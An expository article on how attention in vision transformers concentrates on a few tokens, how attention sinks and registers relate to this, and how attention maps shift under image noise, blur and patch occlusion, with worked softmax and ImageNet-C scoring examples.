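# Concentrated and unstable attention in vision transformers under image corruptions

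## How vision transformers compute attention, and how corruption robustness is scored

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and mixes information between these vectors over a series of layers before predicting what the image contains. It mixes them using self-attention, which computes how much each patch draws on every patch in the image. In many trained models, most of that attention lands on a few patches, and ordinary image damage, such as sensor noise, blur or an object in front of the lens, can move it to different ones. Accuracy tends to drop on the same images. Since 2021, several research groups have tried to spread or steady the attention to make the models more reliable.

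### From an image to attention weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with few changes, using image patches in place of words.

The models train on images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. A 14 by 14 grid divides each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, whose length is 768 in the "Base" size and less in smaller models. Attention by itself ignores order, so shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. The model therefore adds a learned position embedding to each token. The original design also puts a class token, a learned vector tied to no patch,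 at the front of the sequence, for a total of 197 tokens. The classifier uses only the final state of the class token to name the object. Some later designs drop the class token and average the final patch tokens instead.

A self-attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so gives it a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, while the value is what the token passes on. Take a pair of tokens i and j. The dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, is the logit of the pair. Softmax exponentiates all the logits in row i and divides each result by the row's total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The layer's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all N tokens stacked as the rows of matrices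 Q, K and V, the whole operation reads

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

and the N by N matrix softmax(QKᵀ / √d) is the attention map.

The divisor √d controls how sharply softmax concentrates weight on the highest-scoring tokens. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, a common choice, the undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and a token scoring 8 above another would receive nearly 3,000 times its weight. Dividing by √64 reduces that gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7. They added the divisor to help training, because they suspected that large dot products push softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small. Several remedies for concentrated attention change this same step, by rescaling the logits or replacing softmax.

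Each layer runs this computation in several parallel "heads" (12 in the Base model), each with its own matrices and attention map. The layer joins the heads' outputs and projects them back to 768 numbers per token. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The model has 12 of these layers, so a single image produces 144 attention maps, with about 5.6 million attention weights in total. A residual connection adds the input of each attention step to its output, so a token carries its previous content forward whatever the attention weights are.

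### Reading an attention map

Suppose an image had only three patches, and that in one head the logits were 1, 2 and 0 for token 1, then 0, 2 and 1 for token 2, and 0, 1 and 0 for token 3. The first weight in the map is e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.24, and the rest follow in the same way:

| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| output token 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
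| output token 2 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| output token 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Each row of the attention map contains the weights that one token gives to all the tokens. The attention output for token 1, for example, is 0.24 times the first value vector plus 0.67 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. Each column shows how much attention the tokens together give to one token. The middle column sums to about 1.9 out of a total of 3, and the outer two sum to a little over 0.5 each, so token 2 dominates this map. Every row sums to 1, but in a map of N tokens a column can sum to anything between 0 and N. If attention over 196 tokens were perfectly even, every cell would be 1/196, or about 0.005.

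A column of the attention map becomes dominant only when many rows give high weight to the same token. Sharp rows alone are not enough, because if every token attended almost entirely to itself, each row would have one large entry but each column would still sum to about one. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) plots the 196 by 196 map as a heat map, where dominant columns appear as vertical lines, and calls this pattern token overfocusing.

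Because each row has a fixed total, raising one logit also lowers the other weights in the row. If the logit between tokens 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 2 and the other logits stay the same, the first row becomes 0.16, 0.42, 0.42, and token 2's weight falls by more than a third. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, describe this as competition between tokens and regard it as useful because it promotes the selection of particular tokens. It also means that damage to one patch can change the weights on undamaged patches.

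Published attention maps can be misread. Guo and colleagues average over the heads before plotting, and an average can look spread out even when each head concentrates on a different token. By the last layer, the vector at position j has absorbed information from many other patches, so large weights in column j show that the model draws on that vector, which is not quite the same as drawing on the pixels at that position. And a token with a large weight but a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing to the output.

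### The baseline models

Most of the evidence on unstable attention comes from four families of model. DeiT, introduced in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), keeps the architecture of the original vision transformer but is trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The original reached its best results after training on some 300 million privately held images. Swin, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. It computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches, which it shifts between successive layers so that information can cross the borders. RVT, the Robust Vision Transformer introduced in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021), combines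 components that its designers had first tested for their effect on robustness. Its extended version, RVT*, adds position-dependent scaling of the logits and patch-by-patch data augmentation. FAN, the Fully Attentional Network of Zhou and colleagues, applies attention across feature channels as well as tokens, and its "Hybrid" versions use blocks from the convolutional network ConvNeXt for the early stages.

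Swin's attention maps need separate treatment because each covers only the 49 tokens of one window. Until the last stage, where a 224-pixel image fits into a single window, no token can receive attention from the whole image within one layer.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The main yardstick for common corruptions comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, of which there are 50,000 in 1,000 classes, and damaged them algorithmically in 15 ways:

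- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation set at five severities each, from negligible to severe, producing 75 corrupted versions and 3.75 million test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it, but they allow standard augmentation and training with other distortions. Two models with identical attention layers can therefore score differently because they were trained differently, so a comparison between attention mechanisms is informative only when the training recipe is the same.

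The scoring works one corruption at a time. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, that is, the share of images for which its top prediction is wrong, and let A(s, c) be the error rate of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as the reference. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

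In an invented example, a model's error rates under fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent at the five severities, and AlexNet's are 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96 percent. The sums are 250 and 400, so the model's corruption error for fog is 250/400, or 62.5 percent. The mCE is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich list these errors for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, rounded to whole numbers. They range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass and add up to 1,153, which gives an average of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference is due to rounding.

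Corruption error is scaled by AlexNet's error, so a point of mCE differs from a point of accuracy. In the fog example, AlexNet's average error is 80 percent, so one point of corruption error corresponds to 0.8 points of actual error. The same number of extra mistakes raises a model's corruption error more when AlexNet's error on that corruption is lower.

The mCE also depends on clean accuracy, so a model that classifies clean images better will usually have a lower mCE even if corruption hurts it just as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error rate from each corrupted error rate, for both the model and AlexNet, before taking the ratio. ResNet-50, for example, does better than AlexNet on mCE (76.7) but worse on relative mCE (105.0), because it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images but its accuracy falls further from its clean level.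 Zhou and colleagues use a simpler correction, the retention rate, which is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. A model that scores 80 percent on clean images and 60 percent on corrupted ones has a retention rate of 75 percent.

Averages reported "on ImageNet-C" can cover different corruptions. The detailed accuracy table in Zhou and colleagues has 16 columns, including speckle noise, Gaussian blur and colour saturation, which Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied as extras for validation. It omits zoom blur and elastic distortion, so an average over its columns is not strictly comparable with one over the standard 15 corruptions.

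ImageNet-C also has no occlusion test, which is a more serious gap for a subject that includes covered patches. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) lists occlusions, translations and rotations among the common perturbations missing from it. Snow and frost hide parts of a scene, but none of the 15 corruptions blanks out a chosen region and leaves the rest intact, so claims about occlusion need their own experiments.

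### Other benchmarks, and adversarial attacks

Studies of attention often report results on three other test sets. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified. ImageNet-R contains pictures of ImageNet objects in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. For both, researchers report accuracy, so higher is better. ImageNet-P, also by Hendrycks and Dietterich, consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Its score, the mean flip rate, is how often the model's top prediction changes, again divided by AlexNet's figure, so lower is better.

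Adversarial attacks test a model differently, using small pixel changes computed to make that particular model fail. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel in a single step by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. PGD is usually the harder test because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

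Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to that classifier, and adversarial robustness as its performance under the small change that harms it most. The distinction matters for research on attention because some redesigns have been tested mainly on adversarial attacks. Mao and colleagues chose RVT's components largely based on results against the FGSM attack, and report that their robustness benchmarks correlate positively in most cases. But the two kinds of robustness don't always go together. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that other researchers had already broken still made predictions considerably steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather.

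## How attention concentrates on a few tokens

### Token overfocusing in FAN and RVT

FAN-B-Hybrid, the Base-sized hybrid version of FAN, computes attention over a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. When Guo and colleagues plotted the attention map of its last layer, they saw a few vertical lines on a nearly empty background. Each row had most of its weight in a handful of columns, and these columns were largely the same across rows, so most of the 196 tokens received almost no attention. Guo and colleagues informally define token overfocusing as this combination of concentrated rows and shared columns.

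*Supplementary Materials for "Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers"*, by Guo, Stutz and Schiele, shows attention maps from six of the model's 16 layers. The lines become more obvious from layer 7 to the last layer, and attention in the deep layers concentrates on the same tokens. The problem is more severe in RVT-B, the Base-sized RVT, which often relies on fewer than 5 tokens. The lines are also easy to see in a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a street scene. Attention there covers more tokens, because images of up to 2048 by 1024 pixels produce far more of them. Guo and colleagues also list DeiT among the affected models, but their published maps come only from FAN-B-Hybrid and RVT-B.

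Most of this evidence is visual. The figure of "fewer than 5 tokens" comes from reading plotted attention maps for a few example images, and no one has published a count of how many tokens hold, say, 90 percent of the attention across ImageNet. Guo and colleagues did measure two kinds of similarity over the whole dataset. The similarity between a model's attention on clean and noisy images was very low for FAN-B-Hybrid. The similarity between heads in the same layer averaged 0.63, where 1 means identical. This agreement between heads makes it less likely that averaging them before plotting made the maps misleading. But neither measure captures concentration, since two heads that both spread their attention evenly would have a similarity of 1.

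### Putting a number on concentration

Row entropy measures how narrowly a single token attends. For row i of an attention map A with N tokens, it is

H(i) = −[A(i,1) ln A(i,1) + A(i,2) ln A(i,2) + … + A(i,N) ln A(i,N)]

The entropy H(i) is zero when one token gets all the weight and ln N when all N tokens get equal weight. Raising e to the power H(i) gives an effective number of tokens, which is easier to interpret. A row that splits its weight evenly over 5 tokens has an effective number of 5. In the three-token example from the previous section, the first row (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) has an entropy of 0.83 and an effective number of 2.3.

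Column sums show whether different rows concentrate attention on the same tokens, which entropy doesn't. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an unusually attended token as one whose column sum exceeds the average by some large factor. Each row sums to 1, so the average column sum is also 1 and the factor is itself the threshold. The survey gives 1,000 as an example from earlier work. That threshold is too high for a standard vision transformer with 196 tokens, where a column can sum to at most 196.

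Cosine similarity also compares the rows directly, by dividing the dot product of two rows by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the rows are proportional and 0 when they put weight on no token in common. In the three-token example, any two rows have a similarity of at least 0.95 because all the rows favour token 2.

Cosine similarity can overstate how alike two rows of a large attention map are, because softmax never produces an exact zero and many tiny weights add up. Suppose two rows each give 10 percent of their weight to a different token and spread the rest evenly over the other 195. Their similarity is 0.36, even though they concentrate on different tokens. Guo and colleagues avoid this by first setting every weight below τ/N to zero, where N is the number of tokens. They settled on τ = 2, which sets the cutoff at twice the even share, or about 0.01 for 196 tokens, and lowers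 the similarity in this example to 0. They also compare each row with the average row, which takes 196 comparisons instead of the 19,110 needed for all pairs. They built this measure as a training penalty and report no values of it for unmodified models.

Four idealised maps of 196 tokens show why one number isn't enough (the similarities here are without the cutoff):

| Attention map | Effective tokens per row | Largest column sum | Similarity between rows |
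|---|---|---|---|
| every row perfectly even | 196 | 1 | 1 |
| every token attends only to itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| every row splits its weight over the same 5 tokens | 5 | 39 | 1 |
| every row gives 90 percent to the same token and spreads the rest | 2.3 | 176 | 1 |

The last two maps are overfocused. Entropy alone would also flag the second map, and row similarity alone would flag the first.

### High-norm tokens and registers

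Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found concentrated attention while studying why DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, did poorly at object discovery, the task of locating objects from a model's internal features alone. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background. The tokens at those spots had about ten times the usual norm (the length of a token's vector). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, while 2.37 percent had norms above 150, a cutoff they chose by hand.

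These high-norm tokens emerged at around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training run, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. The patches beneath them closely resembled their neighbours, so the model could overwrite them while losing little information. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens to see what information each kind held. The linear models identified a token's position 41.7 percent of the time from ordinary tokens and 22.8 percent of the time from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch. But they were better for classifying the whole image, with 69.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet against 65.8 percent for ordinary tokens, and 79.1 percent against 17.1 percent on a dataset of aircraft types.

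Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They added registers, which are extra learned tokens that enter with the patches and that the model discards at the end. They used four, though one was enough to remove the visible spots. When trained with registers, three models no longer had high-norm patch tokens: DINOv2, OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, a later training recipe in the DeiT line. The share of objects located correctly on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4 percent for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 percent for DeiT-III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, rising from 84.3 to 84.8 percent for DINOv2 and staying at 84.7 percent for DeiT-III.

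*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, confirmed the core findings on the largest DINOv2 model but narrowed several claims. High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, including the smallest DeiT-III tested, so size alone doesn't explain them. In Swin, they clustered on coherent parts of the image instead of appearing as isolated spots. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its token grid in stages, they were worse than ordinary tokens for classifying the image (63.5 percent versus 69.3 percent), the reverse of the result for plain vision transformers.

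Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that some patches in the Large DINOv2 model dominated the attention map without having unusually high norms. Darcet and colleagues had used "high attention" and "high norm" interchangeably, which worked for the one model they analysed in detail.

### How a sink forms and what it does

A token that draws heavy attention while carrying little information is called an attention sink. The term comes from research on language models, where the first word of a text is often a sink.

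Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced how sinks arise in a Base-sized OpenCLIP model. The norms of certain patches jump in layer 6, right after the small network that processes each token separately, and those patches then receive heavy attention. Fewer than ten neurons in that network are consistently very active at the affected patches. To test whether such neurons cause the sinks, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. The same method also moved both to an added blank token, which gives a trained model a register without retraining. For DINOv2, this raised object discovery from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent of a model trained with registers, and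 left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, describe a mechanism that helps explain why an extreme token attracts attention so reliably. Before each attention step, a transformer rescales every token vector to a standard size. If one or two entries are far larger than all the others, the rescaled vector consists almost entirely of those entries, whatever else the token contained. The token's key and value are then nearly the same for every input. Sun and colleagues observed this in the language model LLaMA2-7B and found similar extreme entries in the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They found none in MAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in missing patches.

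The survey by Su and colleagues links the usefulness of such a token to softmax. The weights in a row must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the query, so a head that should contribute nothing still has to put its weight somewhere. A sink can absorb it. Writing s for the sink and v for the value vectors, the attention output for token i is

A(i,s) v(s) + the sum of A(i,j) v(j) over all other tokens j

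If the sink's value vector v(s) is close to zero and token i attends to the sink with weight A(i,s) = 0.9, the head's output shrinks to a tenth of what the other tokens would supply on their own, and the residual connection carries token i forward almost unchanged. The survey reproduces measurements from a vision transformer whose heavily attended background patches have small value vectors. If v(s) is larger but the same for every image, the sink adds a fixed vector, or bias term, to the output.

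This arrangement produces extreme values as a by-product. In a map of 196 tokens where all other logits are equal, the sink needs a logit about 7.5 higher to receive 90 percent of a row's attention, and about 9.9 higher to receive 99 percent. Since softmax can't reach 100 percent, training can keep pushing the logit up.

Sun and colleagues tested the bias interpretation by changing the extreme entries in a Large CLIP model. Setting the two largest to zero lowered its ImageNet accuracy substantially, while fixing them at their average over many images made almost no difference. The model therefore relies on these values but doesn't need them to vary with the image. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons that cause sinks in OpenCLIP without providing a substitute, accuracy fell by about 20 percent.

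Sun and colleagues replaced each register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy went from 81.9 to 81.7 percent in the smallest DINOv2 model and stayed at 87.0 percent in the largest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that registers serve as working memory for the whole image. Registers do contain information about the image, since Jiang and colleagues could classify ImageNet images with 83.1 percent accuracy from a single trained register. But the model doesn't seem to depend on that information, at least for classification, because it performs about as well with the averaged registers.

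### Are overfocused tokens attention sinks?

Overfocusing describes how attention is distributed across tokens. Calling a token a sink also makes a claim about its content, and Su and colleagues state explicitly that heavy attention alone doesn't make a token a sink. Guo and colleagues call the heavily attended tokens "important" and suggest that these tokens fail to capture robust information, but they don't report the tokens' norms or value vectors, or check whether the tokens lie on the object or the background.

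The two phenomena look alike. Both start partway through the network, at layer 7 of 16 in FAN-B-Hybrid and around layer 15 of 40 in the largest DINOv2, and persist to the end. They also involve similar numbers of tokens, with "fewer than 5" in RVT-B. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) count two or three sinks per image in CLIP and DINOv2, and 2.37 percent of 196 tokens would be four or five. Lu and colleagues also show that sinks produce the same vertical pattern. In layers 9 and 10 of a Large CLIP model, the tokens that will become sinks attend strongly to themselves and to the class token, and by layers 11 to 13 they draw a large share of attention from all tokens.

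Findings about sinks may not apply to FAN and RVT. Most work on sinks concerns models trained on captions or without labels, whereas FAN and RVT learn from ImageNet labels, although the outliers in DeiT-III show that training on labels can produce them too. FAN-B-Hybrid also has convolutional early stages, and the results for Swin and PVT suggest that high-norm tokens behave differently in architectures that depart from the plain design. Baxevanakis and colleagues also showed that a heavily attended token need not have a high norm.

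Behaviour under noise seems to be the strongest evidence against treating sinks and important tokens as the same. Su and colleagues describe sinks as stable across inputs, while Guo and colleagues report that Gaussian noise can change the set of important tokens entirely. But Su and colleagues are referring to the size of the activations, and they make no such claim about their position. Sun and colleagues found the extreme activations in seemingly random patches, with nearly the same values from one image to the next. A sink could therefore move to another patch under noise and still serve the same function.

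Suppose an attention row gives 60 percent of its weight to a sink at one patch and spreads the rest evenly over the other 195 tokens. Noise then moves the sink to a different patch, with the same weight and value vector. The sink still contributes 0.6 times its value vector to the output, but the cosine similarity between the original and new rows is about 0.01, which makes the attention appear to have changed completely.

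Two experiments show that sinks can move like this. Lu and colleagues repeatedly masked the strongest sink in CLIP, and each time another token replaced it, in a roughly fixed order. Jiang and colleagues could place sinks at any position they chose. Neither experiment involved noise or blur, so they show that the explanation is possible but don't confirm it.

On this evidence, many of the overfocused tokens in FAN and RVT are probably sinks, but nobody has shown this. Researchers could check fairly easily by recording the favoured tokens' norms and value vectors on clean and noisy copies of the same images, and comparing both the attention maps and the attention layers' outputs. If the maps diverged while the outputs stayed similar, much of the measured instability would be harmless.

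### Defect or useful function

Guo and colleagues treat concentrated attention as a weakness. If nearly every token attends to the same few, damage to those few can corrupt the whole layer's output, whereas a model that attends to many tokens can still use the undamaged ones. This argument assumes that the favoured tokens carry content the model needs. It is much weaker if they are mostly sinks, because a sink contributes the same thing regardless of the image.

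The interventions by Sun and Jiang and their colleagues support the view that concentration is useful, and Lu and colleagues call it critical for producing good features. But these results come from models that had already learned to rely on sinks, and removing any part a network depends on will hurt it, so they don't show that a network needs sinks in the first place. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no such tokens, and Guo and colleagues trained FAN models with much more evenly spread attention without losing clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues also trained small language models with an explicit bias term in the attention formula, and the extreme activations disappeared with no loss of performance.

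A sink can be useful to the network but still do harm because of its location. Darcet and colleagues take roughly this position, writing that the behaviour is "not bad in itself" but destroys local information when it happens inside patch tokens. Jiang and colleagues used this effect to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which words written on an object mislead the model about what the object is. Moving the sinks onto the text cut the attack's success rate from 50.5 to 7.5 percent, about the same as the 7.6 percent achieved by blanking out the text's pixels.

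This suggests one way a shifting sink could cause errors under corruption. On a clean image, sinks tend to form on uniform background, where they erase little useful information. Noise makes neighbouring patches less alike, so the background may no longer stand out as redundant, and a sink that formed on the object instead would erase information about part of it. This conjecture would reconcile the two views, since the same mechanism would be harmless on clean images and damaging on some corrupted ones.

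Registers offer a way to test whether vision transformers struggle with corrupted images because attention sinks move between patches or because of the concentration itself. Attention is still concentrated in models with registers. In the largest DINOv2 model trained with them, Sun and colleagues found that the class token gave most of its last-layer attention to a single register, and the survey likewise describes registers as relocating sinks. But a register starts from the same learned vector for every image, so noise can't damage it directly or change its position. Registers should therefore make attention steadier and lower the mCE if the problem is moving sinks, but help much less if it is concentration.

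No published test appears to compare the same model with and without registers on ImageNet-C, or to measure how registers affect attention stability. The closest result is in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025), which combined the class token with the average of the registers as input to the final classifier. With the largest DINOv2 model, this raised accuracy by 1.46 to 2.71 percent on three sets of images that differ from the ImageNet training data. On ordinary ImageNet images, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no clear benefit from adding registers to the classifier. The two results hint that registers hold useful information about unusual images, but both concern the classifier's input and don't show whether registers keep attention stable when an image is damaged.

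Registers may also be imperfect substitutes for the high-norm patch tokens they replace. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that in self-supervised models, register features align more with high-level concepts, while high-norm patch tokens align more with structure and texture. Noise and blur alter an image's texture more than its content, so they may affect an attention sink in a patch token more than one in a register.

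## How attention maps shift under noise, blur and occluded patches

Researchers run a clean photograph and a damaged copy of it through the same model and compare the attention maps. The maps often differ a great deal, which makes concentrated attention more of a concern than it would be if the model favoured the same tokens in both images. It is less clear why the maps differ, or whether the difference makes the model fail.

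### Measuring attention stability

Attention stability is the cosine similarity between a model's attention on a clean image and on its corrupted copy. For one head in one layer, with A as the clean map and A′ as the corrupted one, it is

S = [sum of A(i,j) A′(i,j) over all i and j] / (‖A‖ ‖A′‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in A. Attention weights are never negative, so S lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a row splits its weight evenly over 5 tokens on the clean image and over 5 tokens on the damaged one, and only 2 tokens are in both groups. The similarity of the two rows is then 2/5, or 0.4.

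A high score doesn't mean the attention is useful. A model would score 1 on every image if its attention were perfectly even, or if every token attended only to itself. A low score can be harmless, for instance when a sink moves to another patch and keeps the same value vector.

Guo and colleagues compared FAN-B-Hybrid's attention maps for clean and corrupted ImageNet images across all layers, keeping the heads separate. They call the similarity "extremely low" but show it only as a box plot and give no average.

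Guo and colleagues mapped attention in individual layers of FAN-B-Hybrid. Overfocusing becomes obvious from layer 7, but they report a severe shift across all the intermediate layers. If the less concentrated early layers also shift, overfocusing can't fully explain the instability. Part of the instability in later layers may also come from earlier ones, since each layer computes its queries and keys from tokens that the noise has already altered.

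### Occluding one patch in ten

Gaussian noise affects the whole image. *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) studies local damage by replacing a random 10 percent of patches, about 20 out of 196, with random noise. The model is RVT-Ti, the Tiny version of RVT. For one example image, the similarity between clean and occluded attention, averaged across layers, was 0.43. A histogram for the whole ImageNet validation set, with one random mask per image, shows the same kind of shift.

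If the occluded tokens lost all their weight and the other tokens kept their proportions, the similarity would average between about 0.90 and 0.95 over many random masks, however concentrated the rows were. The observed value of 0.43 is far lower, so attention among the intact patches probably changed as well. However, a single mask could lower the similarity this much without any other change if it happened to cover the few tokens with the most weight in most rows.

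Another example image shows how much the type of damage matters. Guo and colleagues applied three kinds of damage to the same 10 percent of patches and recorded RVT-Ti's confidence in the correct class:

| Treatment of the selected patches | Confidence in the correct class |
|---|---|
| none | 63.8% |
| noise added on top, at the highest ImageNet-C severity | 61.3% |
| patch content replaced with random noise | 17.3% |
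| five-step PGD attack | 3.1% |

Adding noise lowered the confidence by only 2.5 points, while replacing the patches lowered it by 46.5 (the paper also gives this drop as 56.5, apparently by mistake). Guo and colleagues suggest that a noisy patch still contains enough of the original picture for the model to relate it to neighbouring patches. Replacing the patch removes that information. The PGD attack was even more harmful, although it leaves most of the picture in place.

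The position of the occluded patches also matters. When Guo and colleagues drew 100 random masks for each image, the accuracy of RVT-Ti, 79.2 percent on clean images, ranged from roughly 60 to 75 percent depending on the masks. They also trained a small network to pick the patches whose occlusion changes the model's intermediate features most. It tended to choose key parts of the object, such as a dog's eyes. For the Base-sized models, Guo and colleagues report these accuracies with 10 percent of patches occluded:

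| | Clean images | Random patches occluded | Patches chosen by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B | 82.6% | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9% | 73.7% | 62.9% |

Randomly occluding about 20 patches harmed RVT-B nearly as much as Patch-Fool, an attack that optimises the pixels of a single patch and reduced the model's accuracy to 69.3 percent.

### Measurements on blurred images

Blur removes fine detail and reduces the differences between neighbouring patches, whereas noise adds new differences. The two could therefore shift attention in different ways, but most published measurements of attention stability use Gaussian noise or occlusion. Guo and colleagues report segmentation results on blurred street scenes, but they compare the predicted labels rather than the attention maps.

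Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared a Base-sized vision transformer's attention on clean images with its attention on copies with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Their methods include a cosine comparison, but the results they report are for row entropy, averaged over heads and tokens in each layer.

For both blur and noise, the difference in attention entropy between clean and damaged images was negative in the early layers and positive in later ones. Both corruptions therefore change how widely the model spreads its attention, and the direction of the change depends on depth. Gao and colleagues contradict themselves by interpreting both the negative early values and large positive values as more concentrated attention on the damaged image, so it remains unclear which sign indicates concentration.

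Entropy also doesn't measure which tokens receive the most attention, and this is what Guo and colleagues saw change under noise. If a row gives 67 percent of its weight to one token on the clean image and 67 percent to a different token on the blurred image, with the rest spread evenly both times, its entropy stays the same. The blur results therefore can't be compared with the noise results for FAN, and they don't show whether blur moves attention to different patches.

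### How softmax responds to a change in the logits

Softmax offers one explanation for why a damaged image can produce such a different map. Within a single row, let z_j be the logit of token j and a_j its attention weight. If the logit of token k changes slightly, the weight of token j changes at the rate

∂a_j / ∂z_k = a_j (δ_jk − a_k)

where δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise. A token's weight therefore responds to its own logit at the rate a_j (1 − a_j). In a perfectly even row of 196 tokens, this rate is about 0.005. For a token that holds 67 percent of the weight it is 0.22, more than 40 times higher. It peaks at 0.25, when the token holds exactly half the weight.

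The derivative describes small changes. For a large one, it is easier to compute the weights before and after. Take a row of 196 tokens in which one logit is 6 and the others are 0. The leading token gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 195) = 403.4 / 598.4 = 0.67 of the weight, and each of the others gets 0.0017. If noise moves the peak to a different token, so that the old leader drops to 0 and the new one rises to 6, the cosine similarity between the two rows is

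(2e⁶ + 194) / (e¹² + 195) = 0.006

With a peak of only 1, the leading token gets 0.014 of the weight, and the same move leaves a similarity of 0.985. The similarity drops quickly in between:

| Peak logit | Weight of the leading token | Similarity after the peak moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.095 |
| 6 | 0.674 | 0.006 |

A model with spread-out attention can therefore score well on stability even if its weak preferences change completely.

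The comparison is somewhat biased toward even attention, because moving a peak of 6 takes a much larger change in the logits than moving a peak of 1. If one logit in a perfectly even row jumped from 0 to 6, the similarity between the old and new rows would be only 0.11. An even row is stable as long as the changes in its logits stay small. It is reasonable to expect small changes if the queries and keys are short vectors, since the same proportional damage to a short key changes the logit less. Long queries and keys can produce both sharper peaks and larger errors.

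The similarity can stay high even when a different token takes the largest weight. If two tokens have logits of 6 and 5.5 and noise swaps these values, the similarity is still 0.89 because both tokens keep large weights. A similarity near zero usually means that some logits have moved by several units. Attention sinks could cause such changes, since a patch that becomes a sink suddenly gains a large lead over ordinary tokens.

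A very sharp peak can be more stable than a moderate one. As a_j approaches 1, the factor (1 − a_j) approaches 0, so small changes in the logits barely affect a nearly saturated softmax. If a token's logit leads all the others by 10, the token has 99.1 percent of the weight, and reducing the lead to 9 lowers this to 97.6 percent. Reducing a lead from 6 to 5 lowers the weight from 67 to 43 percent.

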